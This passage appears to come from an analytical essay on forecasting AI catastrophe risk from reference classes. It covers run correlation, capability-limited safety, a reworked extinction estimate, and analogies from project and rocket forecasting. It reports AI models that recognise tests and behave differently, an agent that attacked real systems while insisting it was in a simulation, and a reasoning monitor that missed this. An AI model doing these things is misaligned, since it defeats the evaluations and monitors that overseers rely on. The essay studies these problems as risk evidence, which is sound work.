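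They also forecast how often an AI model answering multiple-choice questions would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no test had yet made the bad choice the more likely one. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

This is good evidence that small tests can provide more information than their failure counts alone. But the forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and they assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. People who want harmful answers will break that assumption by changing their queries until something works. The method also requires measuring the outcome of every query, which is possible for dangerous instructions but not for human extinction.

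### Many runs, few models

An AI model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Luettgau and colleagues analysed 11,650 attempts by four AI models at the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with about ten attempts per task in each setting. On most tasks, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. On those tasks, later attempts add almost no information to the first.

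The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, measures this similarity. It is the variance between AI models divided by the total variance, so it is 0 if all the AI models have the same rate and 1 if every run of a given model ends the same way. If each AI model has *m* runs and there are *N* runs in total, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative about the average rate is

*N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

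For example, in 2026 Anthropic simulated an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a security exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the simulated runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 each did so in about 30%. The variance between these three rates is 0.083 and the average variance within each model's runs is 0.193, so ρ is about 0.083/0.276, or 0.3. This figure is only illustrative, because three models are too few to estimate ρ well.

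| Runs per AI model | Effective runs, 3 AI models | Effective runs, 10 AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 27 |
| 100 | 10 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 33 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 33 |

After about a hundred runs, more runs help only if they test additional AI models, because the effective number of runs cannot exceed the number of AI models divided by ρ.

When accidents are rare, ρ can be tiny even if some AI models have a serious flaw. Suppose a fifth of AI models have a flaw that causes an accident in one run out of 1,000, and the rest never cause accidents. Then ρ would be only 0.0008. Now suppose a forecaster doesn't know how common the flaw is, and five AI models have each completed a million runs without an accident.

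If those five million runs were independent, the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior would give the next AI model a risk of one in 10 million per run. But the runs show only that five AI models lack the flaw. The same prior, applied to AI models instead of runs, gives the sixth an 8.3% chance of having the flaw. That implies a risk of about one in 12,000 per run, which is more than 800 times the first estimate.

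The same thing happens one level up, because AI models in a generation share data and training methods. If the true log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 1 between generations, and of 1 between AI models within a generation, the average for AI has a variance of

1/(number of generations) + 1/(number of AI models),

once there are enough runs to ignore measurement noise. With three generations of four AI models each, that is 0.42. Doubling the number of AI models in each generation reduces it only to 0.38, while adding three more generations of four reduces it to 0.21. A forecast for a new generation also has to allow for how much that generation will differ from the average, and no number of old runs reduces that part.

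### Safe because they are weak

These calculations treat generations of AI systems as exchangeable, but each generation tends to be more capable than the last, so the reasons earlier systems were safe may not apply to newer ones.

Anthropic's 2025 risk assessment focused on Claude Opus 4 and set conditions under which its conclusions would apply to later models. Anthropic (2025) found that Claude Opus 4.1 met these conditions, but that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers more capable models and argues, among other things, that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely. (*Misalignment* means that a system's aims or behaviour conflict with its developers' intentions.) The report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

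METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reviewed the misalignment part of that report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than any safety gained from training or safeguards. They also questioned the report's methodology, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's report for its evidence, so it is more a check on the company's reasoning than a separate investigation.

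If existing AI systems have caused no catastrophe because their capabilities are limited, their record deserves much less weight when estimating the risk from more capable systems. Running a system too weak to cause a catastrophe doesn't test whether a capable one would. Suppose 50 AI models have caused no catastrophe, and the forecaster starts with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which gives a 50% chance that a system able to cause a catastrophe will do so. If all 50 models had been able to cause one, the estimate would fall to about 1%. If each had only a 2% chance of being able to, it would fall to about 38%.

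Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, so nobody can be sure how long this reason for safety will last. In June, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do, although other evidence suggested that it was roughly on trend. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills used in AI research were improving faster and that measurements of them were weaker. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

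Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its two 2026 reports, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary. If the chance of catastrophe depends on capability, a model that includes capability would predict a higher rate as capability grows, even if earlier generations had caused no catastrophes. As with the goal-pursuing technologies discussed earlier, we can't estimate from the record how steeply the rate would rise.

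### When models recognise tests

Much of the safety record comes from tests, and AI models sometimes detect that they are being tested. When they do, their behaviour may be a poor guide to how they behave elsewhere. In its 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may detect tests more often than the company believes.

Suppose an AI model recognises 90% of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise. Its measured failure rate is 1%, while its rate in ordinary use would be 10%. Running more tests would only make the wrong figure more precise. Giving the tests less weight wouldn't correct it either, since their failure rate would still be 1%, so the forecaster has to estimate how much the tests understate the rate in ordinary use.

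Even the direction of the bias is uncertain. When Anthropic ran its simulation on Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might behave better if they believed the consequences were real. But during the original incident, Mythos 5 also repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Edits that made the simulation less plausible hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous.

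XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of being tested. If training explains the improvement, a forecaster should give the newer models more weight and treat the older ones as out of date. But if the newer models did better because they knew they were being tested, the forecaster should trust their results less than the rest of the record.

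### What incident counts include

Records from real use avoid some of these problems but have others. The most detailed public count comes from Anthropic. It searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from its own tests and training, for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and found four incidents, involving seven runs.

The rate depends on the reference class. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts, the model had no opportunity to attack anyone. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which the model might have had internet access found three of the four incidents, or one in 47,000. In the simulation of the worst incident, the rate for Mythos 5 was about 80%. Each figure is correct for its own class, and to use them, a forecaster has to predict how often future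 systems will be in each situation.

The incidents aren't independent either. All four occurred in security tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Four of the seven runs were repeats of one test and attacked the same target. We can learn a good deal from the count about what happens after that particular mistake, but much less about other ways an AI system could cause harm.

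Any such count also misses incidents that nobody detects, and the most serious failures may be the most likely to go undetected. Anthropic's first search left out the transcripts containing the fourth incident, from January 2026. Its audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

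Companies may also delay disclosure. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counted three major incidents across the industry by September. In one, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, and Moody wrote that the company seems to have known for many months before the incident became public. Lists like this show what can go wrong but don't count the runs that went right. A chart by METR (2026) plots incidents by how far the AI overstepped its instructions and how deceptive it was, which helps in judging severity but doesn't give an incident rate either.

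### Small harms and catastrophes

The record of existing AI systems is as good as an insurer's for frequent, minor failures. A company can use the rate at which its current coding assistant deletes the wrong file to estimate the rate for its next one, then correct the estimate within weeks of release. Partial pooling works well here because every AI model has its own failures to count.

To estimate the risk of catastrophe, the forecaster also needs the chance that a smaller incident grows into a disaster. None of the four Anthropic incidents did, but with so few cases the exact 95% upper bound on that chance is still 53%. Anthropic also found no sign that the models had coordinated with each other, pursued goals beyond the task or tried to evade oversight. That is reassuring about those models, but it means the incidents are evidence about recklessness in pursuit of a task and provide little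 information about how often an AI system would try to take control.

People who know the record of current AI systems well can accept it and still worry about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about later models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether good scores on alignment tests reflect good behaviour or training that taught the models to game the tests. She thinks it is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

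A forecaster can still use the incident record for part of the estimate. If a catastrophe would have to begin with an AI system breaking out of its test environment, the frequency of such breakouts puts an upper limit on the risk from that route, at least for systems like those already tested. More breakouts should raise the estimate, and better-isolated test environments should lower it. But this limit doesn't cover routes that don't start with a breakout, such as people gradually handing important decisions to a system that appears to work well.

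## A published estimate of AI extinction risk, reworked

The record of existing AI systems covers only some routes to catastrophe, so a forecaster must combine it with other reference classes to get one overall figure. Freitas-Groff made an early attempt at this in 2023. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave the study a second prize of $37,500, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that superhuman AGI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. The estimates for the share of present human resources that AGI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages from about 16% to 26%.

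Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise and admits to playing "a bit fast and loose" with the model. He offers the figures as a starting point and encourages readers to adjust them.

### What each class measures

The table gives fifty-year extinction figures for the five of the six classes that have them. The last two columns are weighted averages of the estimates within each class, the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds.

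| Class | What it measures | Range | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated risk of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions | Risk estimated from inventions that caused no extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Existing AI systems | Extrapolated chance of eight billion deaths | 0–0.104% | 0.072% | 0.139% |
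| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | 0–58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |
| All classes | | | 3.75% | 0.032% |

The species class can itself be defined broadly or narrowly. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out shortly after humans arrived. Humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average for a great ape is 50%/8, or 6.25%. Across all 450 primate species, the average is 0.11%. He includes all three figures, along with others based on genera, projected mammal extinctions and mammals that people introduced to new habitats. If all 17 estimates had equal weight, the four that describe humans alone would make up about 82% of their sum.

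Humans took thousands of years to cause these extinctions, so a fifty-year figure needs an assumption about how fast AI would act. Freitas-Groff considers two. If AI acts at the pace of a biological species, it causes almost no extinctions in its first fifty years. If its pace depends on how much computation it does, it could have the full effect within that time. His fifty-year average is about three-quarters of his average for a species' whole lifetime. His detailed section on species gives fifty-year averages of 8.24% and 0.907%, slightly higher than those in his summary.

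The known extinction threats include asteroids, supernovae, nuclear war and bioterrorism. Freitas-Groff includes them because people argue that AI, too, could kill everyone. He thinks their rates are probably too low for AI, since killing every human by accident is difficult and a system that pursues goals might do so more easily.

He makes three lists of earlier inventions that could have seemed threatening at the time. His estimates imply that the lists have about 7, 9 and 81 entries. He applies the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior to each, so the estimates differ only because the lists have different lengths. He also calculates the highest risk per invention that would still give such a run of safe inventions a 1% chance. That risk is 49% for the shortest list and 5.5% for the longest. He expects the main estimates to be too high, because the prior starts from even odds of extinction.

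The product class mixes very different outcomes. Its highest figure, 58.5%, is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years. Its lowest, about 2 in 10 billion, is the estimated chance of dying from recalled meat. Freitas-Groff considers this class and the class of existing AI systems the two least informative.

Organisations provide evidence only on takeover. The table shows the fifty-year averages for that outcome.

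| Class | What it measures | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of land, biomass and other resources | 6.0% | 0.014% |
| Organisations | Share of spending, jobs, assets and citizens | 20% | 29% |
| Earlier inventions | Chance that a major invention transforms society | 13.7% | 9.2% |
| Existing AI systems | Extrapolated share of the economy that AI runs | 30.5% | 55.8% |
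| All classes | | 15.7% | 25.8% |

The figures for AI's share of the economy contain a mistake or an unexplained adjustment, because the arithmetic average of 30.5% is below the lowest estimate in its stated range, 34.3%. The geometric average for organisations is high because one of the seven estimates is the share of people who are citizens of a state, 99.9%, which is odds of 999 to 1. With equal weights, including it raises the geometric average from 34% to 60%, before Freitas-Groff halves the result to allow for the possibility that AI acts slowly. Citizenship is an odd measure of what states control, since citizens also own things themselves.

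### Weights and zeros

Freitas-Groff chose the weights himself. He starts with equal weights, reduces them for estimates that largely repeat each other, and sometimes raises a weight because the case for a class seems strong. He gives the most weight to the class of newly dominant species, followed by known extinction threats, and far less to the other classes. He invites readers to copy his spreadsheet and try their own weights.

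His overall averages are mostly a compromise between those two classes. Using them alone, with 60% of the weight on species and 40% on known threats, gives an arithmetic average of 4.0% and a geometric average of 0.029%, close to his 3.75% and 0.032%.

A single zero makes a geometric average zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces each zero with the next-lowest estimate. He also replaces each certainty with the next-highest estimate. Replacing zeros matters most for existing AI systems, where nine of the twelve estimates are zero. To estimate the yearly chance that AI kills eight billion people, he fitted several statistical distributions to the deaths in a database of AI incidents.

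| Treatment of the nine zeros | Arithmetic average per year | Geometric average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 0.0014% | 0 |
| Replaced with the lowest positive estimate | 0.0032% | 0.0028% |

Multiplying by fifty gives the figures in his summary, 0.072% and 0.139%. The second figure, the geometric average, is higher because it comes from the bottom row, while the first comes from the top row. The geometric average also exceeds the stated maximum of 0.104%, but that maximum appears to be the ten-year figure. Over fifty years, the highest estimate would be about 0.52%.

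All three positive estimates come from the Pareto distribution, which gives extreme events much more probability than a bell curve does. None of the distributions passed a test of how well it fits the data. The class therefore provides hardly any evidence about AI, because its positive estimates depend on assuming a Pareto distribution.

### Arithmetic and geometric averages

The arithmetic average of the three megafauna estimates, 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%, is 18.8%. To get the geometric average, we convert them to odds, multiply the odds together, take the cube root and convert back, which gives 4.0%. This is the same as averaging the log-odds. If we add a fourth estimate of one in a million, the arithmetic average falls to 14.1% and the geometric average falls to 0.3%.

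For small risks, the highest estimates largely determine the arithmetic average, and very low ones can pull the geometric average far down. One of the 16 yearly estimates for known threats is a 10⁻⁶⁶⁰ chance that the vacuum of space collapses. With equal weights, this entry alone would lower the geometric average for the class to about 10⁻⁴⁸. The published average is about 7 in 100 million, so Freitas-Groff must have replaced the entry or given it almost no weight.

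The two averages differ by a factor of 13 for the species class and by a factor of more than 100 across all the classes. So the method of averaging accounts for most of the gap between his overall 0.03% and 4%, and the treatment of zeros adds a little.

Which average is better depends on what the estimates represent. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic average is 5.5% and the geometric average is 3.2%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the arithmetic average is exactly right when one of several alternatives applies and each is weighted by its probability. The geometric average is right in other cases, such as when both sources report the same evidence, or when both are overconfident to a particular degree.

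The choice between reference classes seems closer to the first situation. Someone may be unsure whether AI will affect humans as humans affected mammoths, or will turn out no more dangerous than an asteroid. These are alternative possibilities rather than two reports of the same evidence. I would therefore trust the 4% more than the 0.03% as a summary of these classes, but only if the weights are the forecaster's probabilities that AI resembles each class. Freitas-Groff chose his weights according to how plausible and informative each class seemed, which is similar but not the same.

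### Opinion pooling, not partial pooling

Both averages are forms of *opinion pooling*, which combines finished probability estimates. Freitas-Groff estimates a probability for each class separately and then averages the estimates. Partial pooling combines the data instead.

Opinion pooling and partial pooling would respond differently if historians found 70 more inventions that had seemed threatening but proved safe. Adding them to the shortest list would cut the estimate for inventions about tenfold. Under opinion pooling, nothing else would change. Partial pooling would also give more weight to the invention class's own record, and the estimates for the other classes would fall because the broad mean would be lower.

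Opinion pooling also gives no way to check the weights. In a hierarchical model, the weights at least imply a certain spread between classes, which data from more classes could confirm or contradict.

### A smaller version with partial pooling

The calculation below illustrates the method and is not an estimate of the risk from AI. It keeps three classes for which the study's figures imply a count of cases.

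| Class | New arrivals | Extinction events | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major AI companies | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Categories of threatening invention | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Great ape species | 8 | 0.5 | 6.25% |

The count of nine companies is inferred from Freitas-Groff's finding that 11.1% (one in nine) of major AI companies had a critical incident. The count of nine categories is inferred from his 5% estimate for that list. The half event is the loss of half the megafauna species after humans arrived.

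The calculation makes these assumptions:

- Each company, category or species is one independent trial, however long it has existed.
- The loss of half the megafauna species counts as half of an extinction event, and animal extinctions are as informative as human ones.
- Every AI company's systems could have caused human extinction.
- Superhuman AI is an ordinary new member of the AI class.
- The true rates of the classes follow a beta distribution around a broad mean.

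As before, a class with *n* members gets a weight of *n*/(*n* + *k*) on its own rate, where *k* is the number of cases that the broad mean counts for. The broad mean is the average of the three class rates, weighted by the same *n*/(*n* + *k*). With a mean near 2%, a *k* of 100 corresponds to a between-class spread of about 1.4 percentage points, and a *k* of 1 to about 10 points.

When *k* is 1, the weights are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, so the broad mean is

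0.89 × 6.25% / (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.89) = 2.1%.

The AI class has a rate of zero and puts a weight of 0.10 on the broad mean, which gives an estimate of 0.2%.

| Method | Estimated chance of extinction from a new AI |
|---|---|
| AI class alone, observed frequency | 0% |
| AI class alone, Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior | 5% |
| Partial pooling, large spread | 0.2% |
| Partial pooling, small spread | 1.8% |
| Complete pooling | 1.9% |

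The narrowest class contains no events, so it can't provide a usable estimate by itself. Partial pooling replaces the arbitrary Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior with one based on the other classes. When *k* is 1, the new prior is equivalent to about 0.02 events in one case, instead of 0.5.

A larger spread lowers the estimate here because AI's own record is spotless. In the earlier accident example, it raised the estimate because AI systems had a worse record than other technologies. So believing that AI is very different from other classes means relying more on AI's own record, which can raise or lower the estimate.

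### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one or two inputs at a time and repeats the whole calculation.

| Change | Complete pooling | Small spread | Large spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 81 inventions instead of nine categories | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Humans alone instead of eight great apes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| 450 primates instead of eight great apes | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.004% |
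| AI companies not counted as trials | 2.9% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| Humans alone, and AI companies not counted | 5.0% | 5.4% | 18% |

The choice between humans and primates matters most, changing the estimate by a factor of about 30 if the spread is small and more than 250 if it is large. The half event is the only one in the data, so the estimate depends on how many uneventful newcomers share a class with humans. Every figure in the table is also proportional to that half, so using the projected loss of 15.9% of mammal species instead of the 50% loss of megafauna would reduce them all by about two-thirds.

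I don't think the primate version is a good comparison for superhuman AI. Most primates don't threaten animals larger than a lizard, and people worry about AI because it might become the most capable agent on the planet. But using humans alone leaves a single case. Freitas-Groff says the lack of other examples suggests that humans are a special case, but also that humans are the most intelligent species, so a more intelligent AI could be even more dangerous.

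Under a large spread, the next most important input is whether existing AI systems count as trials. Leaving them out raises the estimate from 0.2% to 3.1%. A good argument for leaving them out is that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Without them, the choice of spread hardly matters in the version with eight great apes, because AI has no record of its own to weigh against the broad mean.

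The number of earlier inventions has less effect. Counting 81 inventions instead of nine categories lowers the estimate by less than a factor of four under complete pooling and hardly changes it under a large spread. A forecaster with limited time should spend it on the species comparison and on what existing AI systems could have done, instead of searching for more inventions.

The species data also give a reason to include speed of arrival in a larger model. According to Freitas-Groff, 62–80% of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly. In Eurasia and Africa, where animals had lived alongside humans and their ancestors for much longer, 11–26% died out. The regions also differed in other ways, but if the speed of arrival explains the difference, the risk from AI may depend on whether its capabilities grow gradually or jump.

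Both versions also omit the number of AI systems. Freitas-Groff notes that if each additional system carries its own independent risk, the total risk grows with the number of systems. Treating each company, patent or publication as a separate system raised his estimates by one or two orders of magnitude. That calculation probably overstates the increase, because systems that share designs and training data would tend to fail together.

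### Does the exercise only restate the choice of classes?

A sceptic could object that the analyst picks the classes and decides what counts as a case, then presents the result as if it came from history. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly write in AI as Normal Technology that the choice of class comes down to the analyst's intuition. The last table supports them, since its estimates run from 0.004% to 18%, a wider range than the published one, even though every row uses figures from the same study.

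The objection is right about the final number. Nobody should cite 1.8%, or the study's 4%, as what history implies about AI. But the calculation is still useful because it can show which disagreements matter. Two forecasters don't need to settle whether gunpowder belongs on the list of threatening inventions, since the answer barely affects the result. If they disagree about whether humans should form a class of their own, that helps explain why their estimates differ.

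Freitas-Groff gives a similar reply to the complaint about reference class tennis. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the exercise shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low figure. In his data, only the human effect on megafauna gives an extinction risk in the middle or high double digits. Someone who believes the risk is 60% therefore has to rely heavily on that case or give an argument that doesn't depend on reference classes. He was also surprised by how much higher the figures were for takeover than for extinction, which suggests that the exercise did more than restate his views.

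The takeover figures require some caution, though, because an AI that runs 30% of the economy on its owners' instructions has not taken over anything in the usual sense. Freitas-Groff notes that takeover, as he defines it, could even increase human potential.

### Later estimates

Several more recent estimates use other methods. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks the route to a harmful incident into steps, estimates a probability for each, and combines them in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of which events affect which others. It then calculates the chance of at least one successful incident per year and the expected harm. Like the fault trees in the 1975 reactor study, this method can miss a route that nobody thought of. But some steps may have good reference classes even if extinction doesn't, so the method could be combined with reference classes.

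Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models how likely it is that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. In an earlier survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers the same question, the median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

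The agreement among the models is not strong evidence. Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect their training data, including published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Averaging 241 such answers pools far fewer than 241 independent opinions. The choice between mean and median also matters, since the researchers' mean answer is more than three times their median.

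None of these figures is directly comparable to Freitas-Groff's 4%. Kauk's question includes disempowerment and has no time limit, while the 4% is for extinction alone within fifty years. Both differences would make the 10% higher than the 4% even if everyone agreed about the danger.

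## Evidence on which choice of class forecasts better

Forecasters can test the choice of reference class on common outcomes, such as cost overruns, film revenues and rocket failures, although nobody can check Freitas-Groff's figures against an outcome. In these tests, a group of closely matched cases has usually predicted better than a broad, unsorted class or a couple of favourite analogies. There is much less evidence on AI, and most of it comes from forecasters who disagree about extinction. Their accuracy on nearer events doesn't show who is right.

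### Matching on more features

Project planning is a good field for comparing broad and narrow classes because many finished projects have both a forecast and a final cost on record. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) advises planners to choose a class broad enough for reliable statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, but it doesn't specify how narrow.

Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, tested which choice of class forecasts better on 52 real projects. They asked 76 project managers which features, such as industry, size and country, make two projects comparable, and kept the six best. They then grouped the projects by one or more of these features and corrected each original forecast using the past errors in its group. The table gives the average improvement in percentage points.

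| Number of matching features | Time forecasts | Cost forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 3.56 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 4.12 | 3.52 |
| 5 | 6.89 | 3.82 |
| 6 | 6.56 | 3.15 |

Narrower classes gave more accurate forecasts until the sixth feature was added, when accuracy fell slightly. The results are preliminary, and with so few projects the small drop could be chance. Some loss would be expected, though, because even six features with two possible values each allow 64 combinations, more than the number of projects. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) report the same trade-off in the later journal version, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*. Matching on more features makes forecasts more accurate, but it shrinks the classes and makes the results less reliable.

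The procedure uses each class alone. Partial pooling might avoid some of the loss at six features, because the estimate for a class with two members could also use data from the class that matches on five.

Servranckx and colleagues also tried a larger correction that accounted for the spread of errors in each class. It made the forecasts worse at every level. The accuracy of time forecasts fell by 9.15 percentage points with one matching feature and by 3.60 with six, probably because the correction turned optimistic forecasts into pessimistic ones. A forecaster who wants a safety margin should therefore report it separately from the best estimate.

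*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) compared reference class forecasting with two standard planning tools: Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a project plan many times with random variations, and earned value management, which extrapolates from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting gave the best forecasts of both cost and time on real project data. This is good evidence for using past projects at all, but weaker evidence on how broad a class to use, because the comparison was between methods.

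### Weighting cases by similarity

A forecaster can keep every case and give more weight to the more similar ones, instead of drawing a boundary around a class. For example, a studio predicting a new film's revenue from three earlier films could give more weight to those most like the new one.

| Earlier film | Revenue | Similarity to the new film |
|---|---|---|
| A | $20 million | 0.8 |
| B | $50 million | 0.5 |
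| C | $200 million | 0.1 |

The closest film alone gives a forecast of $20 million, and the plain average gives $90 million. Weighting each film by its similarity gives

(0.8 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 200) / (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1) = $44 million.

In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested a method that forecasts a film's revenue using ratings of its similarity to other films, and found that it beat regression models. Lovallo told McKinsey that the forecasts used only a poster and a one- or two-line description of each film, together with ratings of its similarity to 40 others.

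In their other test, which concerned private-equity investments, a reference class of analogies did better than the few analogies an investor already had in mind. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an experiment of this type, in which a private-equity group forecast the return on one of its investments step by step and arrived at a median of about 50%. The group then compared the investment with others and found that its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The article doesn't report what the investment eventually earned, so it doesn't show that a lower forecast would have been more accurate. It also quotes the head of a film studio who usually compared a new film with one earlier film and had never used more than two.

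Company earnings provide a larger test. In *Forecasting Earnings Using k-Nearest Neighbors*, Easton, Kapons and colleagues forecast a firm's earnings by finding firms whose recent earnings had followed a similar path and using what those firms earned next. On data the model had not seen, this was more accurate than assuming no change or using popular regression models. It also beat more complicated ways of matching firms. There are enough listed companies that a forecaster can be very selective and still have plenty of matches.

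*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tested forecasts of the decisions people made in eight conflicts, a task closer to political forecasting. Experts who forecast without any aid were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. When experts instead listed analogous conflicts and rated their similarity, and an administrator turned this information into forecasts, the forecasts were right 46% of the time. Having experts work together didn't improve accuracy. Accuracy reached 60% among experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, but those experts may have known more about such conflicts, so the method may not explain all of the extra 14 points.

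Similarity weighting avoids a sharp choice between "technology" and "new species" as the reference class for AI. However, people who rate how similar AI is to the first humans often already have a view on extinction, which may influence their ratings. They also can't find out within a year that their ratings were misleading, as a film studio can.

### Projects that seem unique

People who think their case has no precedent are often wrong. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the managers of 219 finished IT projects to rate, from one to ten, how strongly they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Among the 167 projects with cost data, each extra point of agreement was associated with about five percentage points more cost overrun (95% interval roughly one to nine). Ratings were not significantly associated with delays.

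The managers rated their projects' uniqueness after the projects had ended. Some who had overspent may have called their project unique because it had gone badly, so the correlation can't show that a belief in uniqueness causes overruns. *The Uniqueness Trap*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, claims that this bias causes overruns, which the data don't establish.

Their search for precedents is more convincing. They compared the 59 projects rated seven or more with 6,219 others, and for each one they found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry. One manager had given a ten to the installation of standard warehouse software in the Czech Republic. The company had already installed the same package in nearly 1,000 places, all in other countries.

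This record is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that a case is unlike any other. If the 59 were a random sample of such claims about IT projects, the rule of three would put the share that are correct at no more than about 5%. But the projects counted as "similar" here were very similar. A company that has installed a program 1,000 times knows a great deal about the next installation, and no precedent for superhuman AI is nearly that close.

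*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, compared IT with 22 other types of project and found that IT had higher cost risk, mainly because of extreme overruns. A manager who used a broad class that pooled IT projects with roads and buildings would underestimate the chance of a ruinous overrun. A typical IT project resembles other IT projects, even though IT is unusual among types of project. Similarly, a new model might be typical of AI systems even if AI is a very unusual technology.

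*The Uniqueness Trap* describes one case in which the nearest class was distant. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to estimate the cost of dismantling the country's nuclear power plants, which no country had done on that scale. Flyvbjerg had data only on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways, and thought he couldn't help. The official proposed using the cost risk of those projects as a minimum, assuming nuclear work would be riskier, and raising the industry's payments later if necessary.

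This is a sensible way to use a class of doubtful relevance, but it requires agreement about which way the new case differs. Nearly everyone would expect dismantling a reactor to be riskier than building a road, but people who compare AI with past technologies disagree about whether the record of those technologies sets a minimum for AI risk or is already too pessimistic. Sweden could also correct its estimate as the bills came in.

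### New rockets

A new rocket design, like a new AI system, starts without a record, so engineers must estimate its risk from other designs and from an analysis of its parts. Launches soon show how accurate those estimates were. Like the fault trees for nuclear reactors, engineering models of rockets have given estimates that were too low. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) reports that new launch vehicles have failed much more often on early flights than these models predicted. The models usually describe a mature vehicle, after engineers have found and fixed many of its design errors.

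Cross and Vesely counted the first two flights of new and substantially modified vehicles whose developers had already had at least five successful launches. Of 151 such flights between 1980 and 2017, 15 failed. They estimate that a hypothetical new vehicle would have about a 1.3% chance of failure after ten successful flights. Someone who applied that rate to the 151 early flights would have expected about two failures.

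The rate also depends on which new rockets are in the class.

| Class | Failure rate |
|---|---|
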